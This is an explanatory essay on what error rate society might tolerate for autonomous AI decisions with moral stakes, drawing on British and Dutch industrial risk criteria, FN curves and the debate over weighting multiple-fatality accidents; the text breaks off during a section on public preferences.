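# What error rate society should tolerate for autonomous AI decisions with moral stakes

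## What it means to tolerate an error rate

An autonomous AI decision is one that a computer system carries out without a person approving it first. Such a decision has moral stakes when a mistake can kill, injure or wrong somebody. A driverless car brakes or keeps going depending on whether it classifies the shape ahead as a child or a shadow. A medical system picks a drug and a dose. A welfare agency's software wrongly refuses a claim for disability benefit, and a family goes without the money until someone corrects the mistake. No system gets every such decision right, and neither did the people who did the work before it. Whoever allows a system to operate therefore allows some mistakes, even if nobody has worked out how many.

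Nuclear, chemical and aviation regulators faced this problem decades ago and set figures for how often a reactor, a plant or an aircraft may cause deaths. People disagree about whether these figures suit AI, and judging that first requires knowing what they measure.

An error rate is the share of decisions, or the number per hour or per year, in which a system does what it should not. From the rate alone nobody can tell how much harm the system does. That takes two more quantities:

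harm per year = decisions per year × error rate × harm per error

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions is equivalent to 99.99 per cent accuracy. At that rate, a doctor who writes 10,000 prescriptions a year makes one mistake a year, while a system that handles a million prescriptions a day makes 100 mistakes a day, or 36,500 a year. If one in a thousand of those mistakes kills the patient, the system causes 36 or 37 deaths a year. If the system instead decides the same number of benefit claims, and each mistake costs a household one month's income, households lose a total of about 3,000 years' worth of income every year.

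Engineers who assess automated vehicles make the same calculation in more detail. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash in a given traffic scenario by the consequences of the crash and by how often the car meets that scenario, then adds up the results over all the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive itself. A rare scenario with terrible consequences, which a single average would hide, remains visible as a term in the sum.

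The equation should also count two kinds of error separately. A false positive is a false alarm, such as braking hard for a shadow. A false negative is a miss, such as failing to brake for a child. Imagine software that screens a million prescriptions a day for dangerous drug combinations and makes 100 errors. In one setting it raises 90 false alarms and misses 10 dangerous combinations; in another it raises 50 false alarms and misses 50. The error rate is the same in both settings, but if a miss does a hundred times the harm of a false alarm, the second setting does more than four times as much harm as the first. If only 1,000 of the prescriptions are dangerous, the second setting misses 1 in 20 of them, even though those misses are 1 in 20,000 of all decisions.

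The meaning of an error rate therefore depends partly on which decisions or people are counted in the denominator. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, noted that a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless because most people do not hang-glide. It also matters whether errors are counted per use or per unit of time. In the 1992 revision, HSE said the lowest failure probability that anyone could then justifiably claim for safety software was about 1 in 10,000 per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the software to act. For a reactor that needs its shutdown software once a year, that rate means one failure in 10,000 years, whereas for the prescribing system above it meant 100 failures a day.

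Two systems that cause the same total harm per year can distribute it very differently. Individual risk is the chance that an activity will kill a particular exposed person in a given year. If the 36 or 37 deaths from faulty prescriptions fall at random among ten million patients, each patient faces a risk of about 1 in 270,000 a year. If the mistakes all concern a kidney condition that 100,000 of the patients have, those patients face a risk of about 1 in 2,700 and the others face none. Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one harms. It depends on whether the deaths occur one at a time through the year or all in one week after a bad software update, which is why regulators set separate limits on large accidents.

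The word "tolerate" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, are confident that somebody is controlling it, and keep reviewing it and reducing it where possible. They accept a risk when they take it "pretty well as it is". A developer who shows once that an AI system errs in 1 decision in 10,000, and then stops counting, is asking the public to accept the risk. For the public to tolerate it instead, the developer would have to keep measuring the error rate and reducing it where possible.

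### The British tolerability framework

This vocabulary came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its chair, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE recalled that until then people had tended to leave the size of industrial risks to experts, many of whom thought the figures too uncertain and difficult for anyone else. Layfield instead held that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE published its response in February 1988 and printed the comments it received that November. Michael Barnes QC then examined the document at the inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to hazards in general.

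The framework sorts risks into three regions. HSE regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and rules the activity out unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle, tolerable region, the activity may go ahead if the operator has assessed the risk properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which depends on the cost of further safety measures. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and people treat them as trivial in their daily lives. HSE wrote in the 1992 version that these risks "need not claim attention", but added in the 2001 version that the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions applies to them too.

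HSE explained that it chose three regions over a simpler single line because each of the three kinds of criterion that regulators use has weaknesses. An equity-based criterion gives every individual an unconditional right to some level of protection, but regulators who rely on it alone tend to base decisions on worst cases and spend out of all proportion. A utility-based criterion weighs the costs of a precaution against its benefits, but sets no limit on the risk that one person may have to bear for the good of others. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls everywhere, so a furniture workshop would have to be as clean as a medicines factory. HSE's scheme therefore uses equity to set the top line, relies mostly on utility below it, and supplements both with good technical practice.

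HSE attached yearly risks of death to the boundaries:

| Yearly risk of death | What the figure marks | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any substantial group of workers should bear | The riskier groups in risky industries, such as coalface workers and roofers |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from one large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
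| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for people living near a new nuclear power station | What a new station could broadly achieve |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The top of the broadly acceptable region | Electrocution at home |

HSE set the limit for workers first, basing it on the risks they already ran. An annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily put up with; only fishermen and some small groups, among them divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE thought it clear that the maximum for the public, who do not choose the risk and are not paid to take it, should be at least ten times lower. It noted that this limit was, "as it happens", equal to the risk of dying on the roads, but did not derive the limit from that comparison. At the other end, HSE judged one in a million to be a very small addition to the ordinary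 risks of life, which in 2001 it put at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

Barnes proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public near Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any plant in any industry, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because a new station could meet it and show that it had. So the framework already allows for holding a new technology to a stricter standard than the maximum when it can meet one. Barnes also proposed that the average risk to workers on a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make that a standard of tolerability because a company could change the average by counting more or fewer temporary staff or people who never go near radiation. An AI developer can similarly lower an average error rate by including many easy decisions.

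Whether the prescribing system is tolerable under these limits depends on how its risk is distributed. If the risk is spread evenly, it is 1 in 270,000 for each patient, which is tolerable, but the operator must keep reducing it. If the same number of deaths is concentrated among the kidney patients, their risk is more than three times the public limit, and the system may not treat them until somebody repairs it. This distinction is the main thing that a limit on individual risk adds to the harm equation, which gives the same result in both cases.

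HSE's limits transfer only roughly to AI decisions, though. HSE wrote the public limit for people on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society", whereas a patient takes the drug for his or her own good. HSE also set the limit for a single plant, which has a clear boundary. Someone whose car and doctor both rely on the same AI model is exposed to its errors in two places, and it is unclear whether that counts as one source of risk or two. The figures also cover only death, so they give no guidance on a wrongly refused benefit.

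A greater difficulty is that the upper limits seldom affect decisions. HSE wrote in 2001 that they "rarely bite", partly because it had derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. *Great Britain remains among safest places to work*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that HSE counted 126 work-related deaths in Great Britain in 2025/26. If each of the country's more than 30 million workers ran a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, there would be over 30,000. A regulator who borrowed only the outer limits for AI would leave out the duty to do better than the limit, which provides most of the safety.

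Even a very low risk can lead regulators to act. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still stepped up enforcement, because some of the dead were tenants whose landlords had skipped a cheap safety check. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run such activities, even though the historic risk of death was low and regulators normally reserve licensing for hazards like explosives and nuclear plants. In both cases people objected to how the deaths came about and who was responsible. They would probably react the same way to an AI system whose rare errors trace back to a check its operator skipped to save money.

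HSE called the figures guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", and it held in 1992 that Parliament and the public should have the final say in weighing nuclear risks against benefits. The use of the figures in the nuclear industry is now under revision. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* called on the government to define the national standard of tolerability itself, and Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications of the risk definitions were over 90 days late by September 2026. HSE (2025) does not intend to change the principles of the general framework.

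### Other ways of choosing a limit

HSE inferred a standard from behaviour when it based its worker limit on the risks miners and roofers already bore. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to turn this approach, known as revealed preference, into a general method. He assumed that national accident records show the balance a society has settled on between risk and benefit, and that this balance lasts long enough to guide later decisions. He concluded from the records that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, that the risk people accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, and that the death rate from disease serves as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

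Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that it supported little of his mathematics. Starr had found the third-power rule in miners' wages, but once they subtracted the $2.00 an hour a miner would earn for the same work without the danger, the relation between pay and risk became linear. His data on voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve was based on four points, one of which he had placed arbitrarily, and without it the other three gave roughly a sixth power. The two fitted curves crossed, so the factor of 1,000 looked speculative. Much also depended on single assumptions. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but an equally reasonable method gave $100.

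Otway and Cohen also raised a more general objection, which applies to HSE's figure as well as Starr's. Accident records measure the risks people faced but not what they believed those risks to be. Roofers kept working at a risk of 1 in 1,000, but that doesn't prove they knew the number or had a safer job to go to.

Two further methods appear in the literature on automated driving. Minimum endogenous mortality, which Global Railway Review describes as an alternative to ALARP on the railways, starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die and lets a new technology add only a little to any one person's risk. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires only that a new system be no worse overall than the existing one. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists both among the criteria widely used in other sectors.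 United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles also take human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). A rule like GAMAB avoids the question of how many deaths are tolerable in the abstract, but it allows the new system to be as flawed as the old one. It would let a welfare agency whose clerks wrongly refused one claim in ten replace them with software that wrongly refuses one in eleven.

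## Limits on how often large accidents may happen

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it, the British maximum for the public. The plant might kill one resident every ten years on average, or all 1,000 in a single accident every 10,000 years on average. Each resident's risk is the same in both cases, so ruling out one but not the other requires a limit on societal risk.

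Individual and societal risk differ most where the people exposed keep changing. Spouge and Skjong (2015) compared safety criteria across industries for the European Maritime Safety Agency in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, and observed that transport tends to combine low individual risk with high societal risk. A passenger who takes one ferry a year runs very little risk, but one sinking can kill hundreds. Driverless cars and prescribing software also spread their risk over large, changing groups of people.

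Regulators usually draw the limit on an FN curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. To build the curve, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen at a site and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. The analyst then starts with the deadliest accident and adds up the frequencies on the way down. An imaginary chemical site might have four scenarios:

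| Scenario | Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of this scenario (f) | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Average deaths a year (f × N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud reaches a town | 300 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0030 |
| Explosion | 40 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.0040 |
| Tank fire | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.00061 | 0.0025 |
| Small leak | 1 | 0.002 | 0.00261 | 0.0020 |

Spouge and Skjong say the cumulative form often confuses people. The figure of 0.00061 for five or more deaths includes the explosion and the toxic cloud, because an accident that kills 40 people also kills at least five. A plot of F against N forms a staircase that descends to the right. Analysts use logarithmic scales on both axes because deaths and frequencies vary by factors of hundreds or thousands.

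The last column adds up to 0.0115 expected deaths a year, or about one death every 87 years. Adding F for every whole number of deaths from 1 to 300 gives the same total. The explosion, for example, contributes its frequency to F at each of the 40 values from 1 to 40, which is the same as multiplying it by 40. Anyone with an FN curve can therefore calculate the expected deaths from it.

A criterion line on the graph marks the highest frequency that a regulator will tolerate at each number of deaths. Most such lines have the form

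F(N) = C / N^a

where C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and a determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. On logarithmic scales the line is straight and has a slope of −a. If a is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which suits regulators who want to give disasters extra weight.

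### From Farmer to Canvey Island

In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety engineer, proposed a line limiting how often reactor accidents of each size may happen. He measured size by the radioactive iodine released, in curies, and gave the line a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. He also suggested a target of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor meeting Farmer's line would impose on any one person, and suggested that it would be negligible.

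Curies measure how much radioactivity a reactor releases, but the same release does far more harm upwind of a city than on an empty coast. In the late 1970s, G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate proposed reactor limit lines expressed in deaths instead of curies.

The same directorate helped bring the approach to the chemical industry. Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had several hazardous installations, and companies wanted to build more. In 1976, after a public inquiry considered revoking a planning permission there, two ministers requested an investigation of the risks, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. HSE used the directorate's assessments to present its evidence to the Canvey inquiries as levels of individual and societal risk (Nussey, 1992). It concluded that no plant needed to close if the owners made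 the improvements it recommended, and that changes to the proposed developments could remove most of the risk they would add (Hansard, *Canvey Island and Thurrock*, 1979). A second report followed in 1981.

Ministers judged the risk that remained after the improvements to be just tolerable. British officials then used that judgement as a benchmark elsewhere, but they drew different figures from it. In its 1992 nuclear guidance, HSE put the chance of an event at Canvey that killed or seriously injured 1,500 or more people at about 1 in 5,000 a year, and warned that this was probably an overestimate. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which studied the transport of hazardous goods, used the second Canvey report to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths. In 2001 HSE published a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. HSE also traced this limit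 to Canvey, but it is ten times stricter than the committee's.

So the British criterion comes from one political decision about one cluster of plants, most of which already existed. It shares the weakness that Otway and Cohen found in Starr's method, because tolerating a risk from existing plants doesn't show that anyone would have chosen it. HSE wrote that the figures apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. They may not be valid for software that drives or prescribes either, since it differs from a chemical works at least as much as a stadium does.

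### The British and Dutch lines

HSE published a single point and no line. To get a line from it, one has to assume a slope, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, assumed −1. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, which cover sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances.) The rest is arithmetic:

F(50) = C / 50 = 1 / 5,000, so C = 50 / 5,000 = 0.01 and F(N) = 0.01 / N

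The line has less official standing than its frequent use suggests. According to minutes by UKOPA (2007), the pipeline operators' trade association, HSE told operators in March 2007 that the one point was the only formal policy it had declared on FN curves. HSE's directorate for hazardous installations had derived the lines for its own use.

The Dutch guide value for industrial sites is F = 0.001/N² and covers accidents with ten or more deaths. At 50 deaths, the British limit is 2 in 10,000 a year and the Dutch limit is 4 in 10 million, a 500-fold difference. The Dutch line is steeper, so the gap grows from 100-fold at ten deaths to 10,000-fold at 1,000. The imaginary chemical site meets the British criterion at every number of deaths. It comes closest to the limit at 40 deaths, where its frequency is 0.00011 a year and the limit is 0.00025. It fails the Dutch criterion, with a frequency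 900 times the limit at 300 deaths.

Other authorities have chosen still other lines, which Spouge and Skjong collected:

| Criterion | Line | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous goods | 0.1/N | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British industrial sites, from HSE's point | 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
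| Hong Kong industrial sites | 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flemish industrial sites | 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Dutch industrial sites | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Differences in how much Dutch and British people mind a disaster are unlikely to explain a 10,000-fold gap between their countries' limits. Part of the gap comes from how regulators apply the limits, because a strict limit used as a guide may demand less of a company than a lax one that nobody may exceed. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, still questions the merits of a criterion as restrictive as the Dutch one.

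The British line also implies a limit on expected deaths. For a site that sits exactly on the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000, adding up F gives

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.01 × 7.485 ≈ 0.075 deaths a year

or about one death every 13 years. This helps to make sense of a puzzling number in HSE's withdrawn guidance, which puts the upper boundary for expected deaths at 75,000 and gives no unit. It can't mean 75,000 deaths a year from one chemical works. In chances per million a year, though, 0.075 becomes 75,000. The guidance also has a lower boundary, below which the risk is broadly acceptable, at a hundredth of the frequency. Adding up 0.0001/N from 1 to 100 deaths gives 0.00052, which matches HSE's figure of 520.

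The two boundaries are 144 times apart in expected deaths, although the lines are only 100 times apart, because the lower sum stops at 100 deaths and the upper one at 1,000. HSE told the pipeline operators that the vertical drops at those two numbers on its graphs were artefacts of the calculation, but the cut-off does affect the result. With a slope of −1, the sum grows without limit, and every tenfold increase in the largest accident considered adds another 0.023 deaths a year. With the Dutch slope of −2, the sum soon levels off. For accidents that kill between 10 and 1,000 people, a site on the British line would cause an average of one death every 18 years, and a site on the Dutch line about one every 5,000 years.

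### What happened to sites above the line

From 1999, operators of the most hazardous British sites had to report how likely a major accident was and how many people it could affect. HSE used the reports to estimate societal risk around all the country's major-hazard sites. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion. O'Donnell worked on the project at HSE. HSE listed 54 such sites in its 2007 public consultation, and UKOPA's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) gives about 55.

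By HSE's 2001 wording, the risk from these sites was intolerable, but HSE did not treat it that way. Its guidance to inspectors called the top region "uncomfortably high" and explained that HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction on grounds of societal risk alone. Operators were to adopt cheap or moderately priced measures voluntarily, and larger reductions could wait until old plant wore out and safer designs replaced it. In the 2007 consultation, HSE proposed a firmer policy under which operators would have to consider societal risk when they chose their safety measures, and planners would consult HSE about large developments up to twice as far from a site as before. HSE tested its methods on seven sites and aimed to put them into practice in 2010/11.

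Most respondents to the consultation supported taking societal risk into account. But *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reported that the government had still not decided how to do so. Chemical companies had objected that strict criteria could put British firms at a disadvantage abroad.

Much of this reluctance comes from cost. HSE pointed out in 2001 that refusing permission for new houses near a chemical plant is cheap compared with altering a plant and a neighbourhood that already exist. With AI, too, a regulator can probably refuse to license a prescribing system much more easily than it can withdraw one that thousands of clinics rely on, so a limit is most likely to work if it is in force before the system spreads.

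Something similar happened when the Dutch tried to apply their industrial criterion to the risk that Schiphol airport poses to people living nearby. The airport exceeded the limit by a wide margin but stayed open. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the criterion was inapplicable because an airport's benefits to society differ from those of a chemical plant. That may be right, but a criterion can't limit valuable activities if regulators declare it inapplicable whenever one of them fails it. An authority that wants to allow for benefits should say how it will do so before it sees the result.

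### Inconsistent verdicts

Some critics think the lines are unsound even when regulators enforce them. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that judging a site by whether its curve crosses a line can lead to unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions.

The conclusions can be unreasonable because a site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point, however low it is elsewhere. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares two sites whose curves both just meet the line 0.01/N. The first site has only one possible accident, which would kill ten people and happens on average once in 1,000 years, so its expected deaths are 0.01 a year. The second site's curve touches the line at every number of deaths, and its expected deaths are 0.075 a year. Both sites pass, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.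 If the accident at the first site became slightly more frequent, that site would fail and the more dangerous one would still pass.

For the charge of inconsistency, Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a line of 1/N, which is far laxer than any real limit but keeps the arithmetic simple. Plant A has one possible accident, which kills 10 people and happens 0.1 times a year. The limit at 10 deaths is also 0.1, so the plant just passes. Plant B has one possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.01 times a year, and it just passes too. Now suppose someone assesses the two plants as one system and gives it both plants' allowances, a line of 2/N:

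| | Actual frequency, A and B together | Limit (2/N) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 100 or more deaths | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Each plant uses up its whole limit when assessed separately, yet the two together seem to use only 55 per cent of their combined limit. This happens because each plant reaches its limit at only one size of accident, whereas adding the two limit lines raises the limit at every size.

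Assessing the two plants together can even reverse the verdict. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, A and B would each fail alone but pass together. Their combined frequency would be 0.165 against a limit of 0.2 for 10 or more deaths, and 0.015 against a limit of 0.02 for 100 or more. A company could therefore get two intolerable plants approved by submitting a single assessment for both.

Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators minimise the average harm from accidents. An analyst gives each accident a score for the harm it does, multiplies the score by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, the total is the expected deaths. Plants A and B each have one expected death a year and together have two, so a limit of one per plant gives the same verdict whether a regulator assesses them separately or together. Anyone who thinks large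 accidents are disproportionately bad can give them higher scores without losing this consistency.

People who defend FN lines mostly treat them as a way to screen sites. HSE wrote in 2001 that the method had drawbacks but was a helpful tool "if used sensibly". O'Donnell noted Evans and Verlander's objection, cited a reply by the HSE specialist Ian Hirst, and still listed no significant disadvantages of FN curves. In his scheme, three comparison lines divide the graph into four bands, and the band a site's curve falls in guides the first round of planning advice. The curve then helps the assessor see whether most of the expected deaths come from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, which a single total would not show. Spouge and Skjong likewise recommend using the lines as guidelines for identifying where reducing risk may be worth the money.

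This defence works for the curve but only partly for the line. If no accident at a site can kill more than 1,000 people and the site's curve stays below 0.01/N, its expected deaths cannot exceed 0.075 a year. Crossing the line is much less informative, because a site with a single type of accident can do so with expected deaths of little more than 0.01 a year. An assessor can calculate expected deaths from the same scenarios used to draw the curve, so checking both takes no extra work. HSE's inspectors were moving towards using expected deaths before the guidance lapsed, because it told them to prefer that measure to an index that gave large accidents more weight.

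### What counts as one site

In Evans and Høj's example, the verdict on the plants depended on whether an assessor treated them as one system or two. Every criterion of this kind requires someone to make that choice. HSE applies its limit to "a single major industrial activity", meaning one whose risk is assessed as a whole. Its examples are all the chemical units that one company controls within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

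A limit for each site does not limit the national total. If all 1,400 major-hazard sites in Britain were exactly at the limit, an accident that killed 50 or more people would happen somewhere in the country every three or four years. HSE recognised a similar effect in its planning advice. In the 15 years to 1992, it assessed over 5,000 proposed developments near hazardous sites. Each would have added very little to the national risk, but without controls they would eventually have added a significant amount. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances calculated a national figure for transport by multiplying the risk per tonne at Canvey by the total tonnage of dangerous goods handled in Britain. It used the figure as a trigger for closer study, but could not agree on whether any national level of risk was intolerable.

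Kinchin had worked in the opposite direction, from a total to a limit for each reactor. He proposed that the risk of early deaths from all British reactors together should be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites, assumed that there would be 100 reactors, and allotted each a hundredth of the total. His method limits the total risk as long as the assumed number of reactors is right. If the country built 200, each reactor's share would have to be halved.

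Pipelines show how arbitrary the choice of unit can be. HSE's 2001 definition treats a whole cross-country pipeline as one activity. But at the 2007 meeting, HSE accepted that its lines could apply to each kilometre of pipeline, having equated a kilometre with the perimeter of a medium-sized chemical site. The gas industry's own criterion covered a mile, because its code required operators to reassess the population along the pipe in sections of that length. The limit allows a 300-kilometre pipeline one accident that kills 50 or more people every 5,000 years if the whole pipeline counts as one activity, but one every 17 years if the limit applies to each kilometre separately. According to the minutes, British pipelines were far below the intolerable level, so the choice did little harm there.

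Some authorities adjust the limit to the size of the activity. In the Dutch criterion for transporting dangerous goods by road, the permitted accident frequency is proportional to the road's length, while an Austrian criterion for road tunnels uses the square root of the length. One oil and gas company scales its limits to the value of the installation. Spouge and Skjong use ships to explain why some adjustment is necessary. A single limit for all ships is too strict for large ones and too lenient for small ones, and if owners respond by replacing one large ship with several small ones, the total risk may rise.

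Engineers also make the opposite error of applying a limit for a whole site to a single fault. Stanley and colleagues, who advise companies on such assessments, warn that the published criteria cover all the hazards at a site together. If ten faults could each kill 50 people, and an engineer allows each to happen once in 5,000 years, the site as a whole could have such an accident once every 500 years. For driverless cars, a regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies to each vehicle, each company's fleet or all cars that run the same software.

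## Whether a death in a disaster counts for more

The British line lowers the limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so one accident that kills 100 people counts as exactly as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. The Dutch line lowers it with the square of the number of deaths, so the single accident counts as far worse. Specialists call this extra weight multiple-fatality aversion and have argued since the 1970s about whether regulators should apply it.

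They usually write the weight of an accident that kills N people as

weight = N^a

If a is 1, the accident that kills 100 people has a weight of 100, and so do the 100 small accidents together. If a is 2, the large accident has a weight of 100² = 10,000, while the small ones still add up to 100. Each death in the large accident then counts 100 times as much as a death that happens alone. In general, a death in an accident that kills N people counts N^(a−1) times as much as a death that happens alone, so if a is below 1, a death in a disaster counts for less.

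Evans and Verlander's method multiplies this weight by the accident's frequency. An accident that kills 100 people once a century and an accident that kills one person every year both average one death a year. If a is 2, the first scores 100 a year and the second scores 1.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion without choosing a formula for it. People are averse to catastrophe if, between two risks with the same average number of deaths, they prefer the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. The American president and vice president fly separately for this reason. Flying separately makes the loss of one of them more likely, but the loss of both much less likely.

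### The case for extra weight

Some harms grow faster than the number of deaths. If 100 people die in scattered accidents across a country, every town survives. If all 100 come from one village of 300, the school and the main employer may close, and many of the people who would have comforted the bereaved are dead too.

Overwhelmed emergency services are a weaker reason to raise a. A hospital that could save 20 burned patients a week may lose most of 100 who arrive in one night. But those additional deaths are already part of the death toll, N, so an analyst who also raises a to account for them counts them twice.

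The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but Sunstein held that losing two-thirds of the American population is much more than a million times worse than losing 200 people. That is hard to deny, since a country might not recover from such a loss. But a country recovers from a train crash whether it kills one person or 100, so his argument doesn't show that 100 deaths in a crash are more than 100 times worse than one. Using a single exponent for accidents of all sizes hides this difference.

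Another argument concerns trust. HSE's guidance on major hazards separated societal risk from a broader "societal concern" that includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. Large accidents do provoke such reactions. Rasbash's *Criteria for Decisions on Acceptability of Major Fire and Explosion Hazards* traced much of British fire law to a few fires with many victims. A fire in a Liverpool department store was the main impetus for the Offices, Shops and Railway Premises Act, and a 1961 club fire helped bring about the Fire Precautions Act 1971.

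Rasbash also plotted British fires outside the home from 1963 to 1973, extended the curve with larger fires abroad, and found an average slope of −2 between one death and 100. He took this steep slope as evidence of a traditional aversion to disasters. The legal history is better evidence of that aversion than the curve is. Large fires may be rare partly because few buildings hold 100 people who cannot get out, and inferring a preference from accident records has the same weakness here as in Starr's work.

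The last argument is that a disaster reveals something about a technology. People who thought a type of plant was safe learn that it can kill hundreds, and they revise their view of all similar plants. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) considered this argument in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* and concluded that it counts against the formula. If an accident matters partly as a signal of future trouble, its importance depends partly on what it reveals, which may have little to do with how many people it killed. They found insufficient justification for modelling the impact of accidents with any function of N. For example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, so its weight is zero for any positive a, yet it changed how the United States regulated reactors.

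### The case against

Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters leads to more deaths on average. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first would prevent two single deaths a year. The second would prevent an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years, or one death a year on average. If the regulator scores each accident by the square of its deaths (a = 2), the first measure scores 2 a year and the second scores 1,000. The regulator chooses the second, and one more person dies per year on average than if it had counted deaths equally.

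Extra weight can also conflict with fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who wants to balance risks evenly between individuals, other things being equal, must prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a certain number with the same average. Aversion to catastrophe requires the opposite preference. Two people are enough to show the conflict:

| Arrangement | Risk to each person | Average deaths | Average of N² |
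|---|---|---|---|
| One named person dies | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A separate coin toss for each person | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| One coin toss decides whether both die or neither | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

Most people would find it fairer to toss a separate coin for each of two people than to condemn one of them by name. But separate tosses carry a one-in-four chance that both die, so a regulator who sets *a* at 2 has to condemn the named person.

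Keeney assumed that each person's fate is independent of everyone else's, as in the first two rows. In the third row the risk is equal and two deaths are impossible, so fairness and catastrophe avoidance no longer conflict. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends his result to dependent risks. As Rheinberger and Treich summarise it, the conflict remains as long as moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one doesn't make their fates less correlated.

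In some cases, dying together even seems better. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four that must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they split up. But if they all take the same plane, they will almost certainly all live or all die, so nobody will be left to grieve for the others.

### What people prefer

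After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground began a research programme on how to value safety. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) reported the results in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, the main study in early 1994 involved 30 groups of six to eight people who all used both cars and the Underground.

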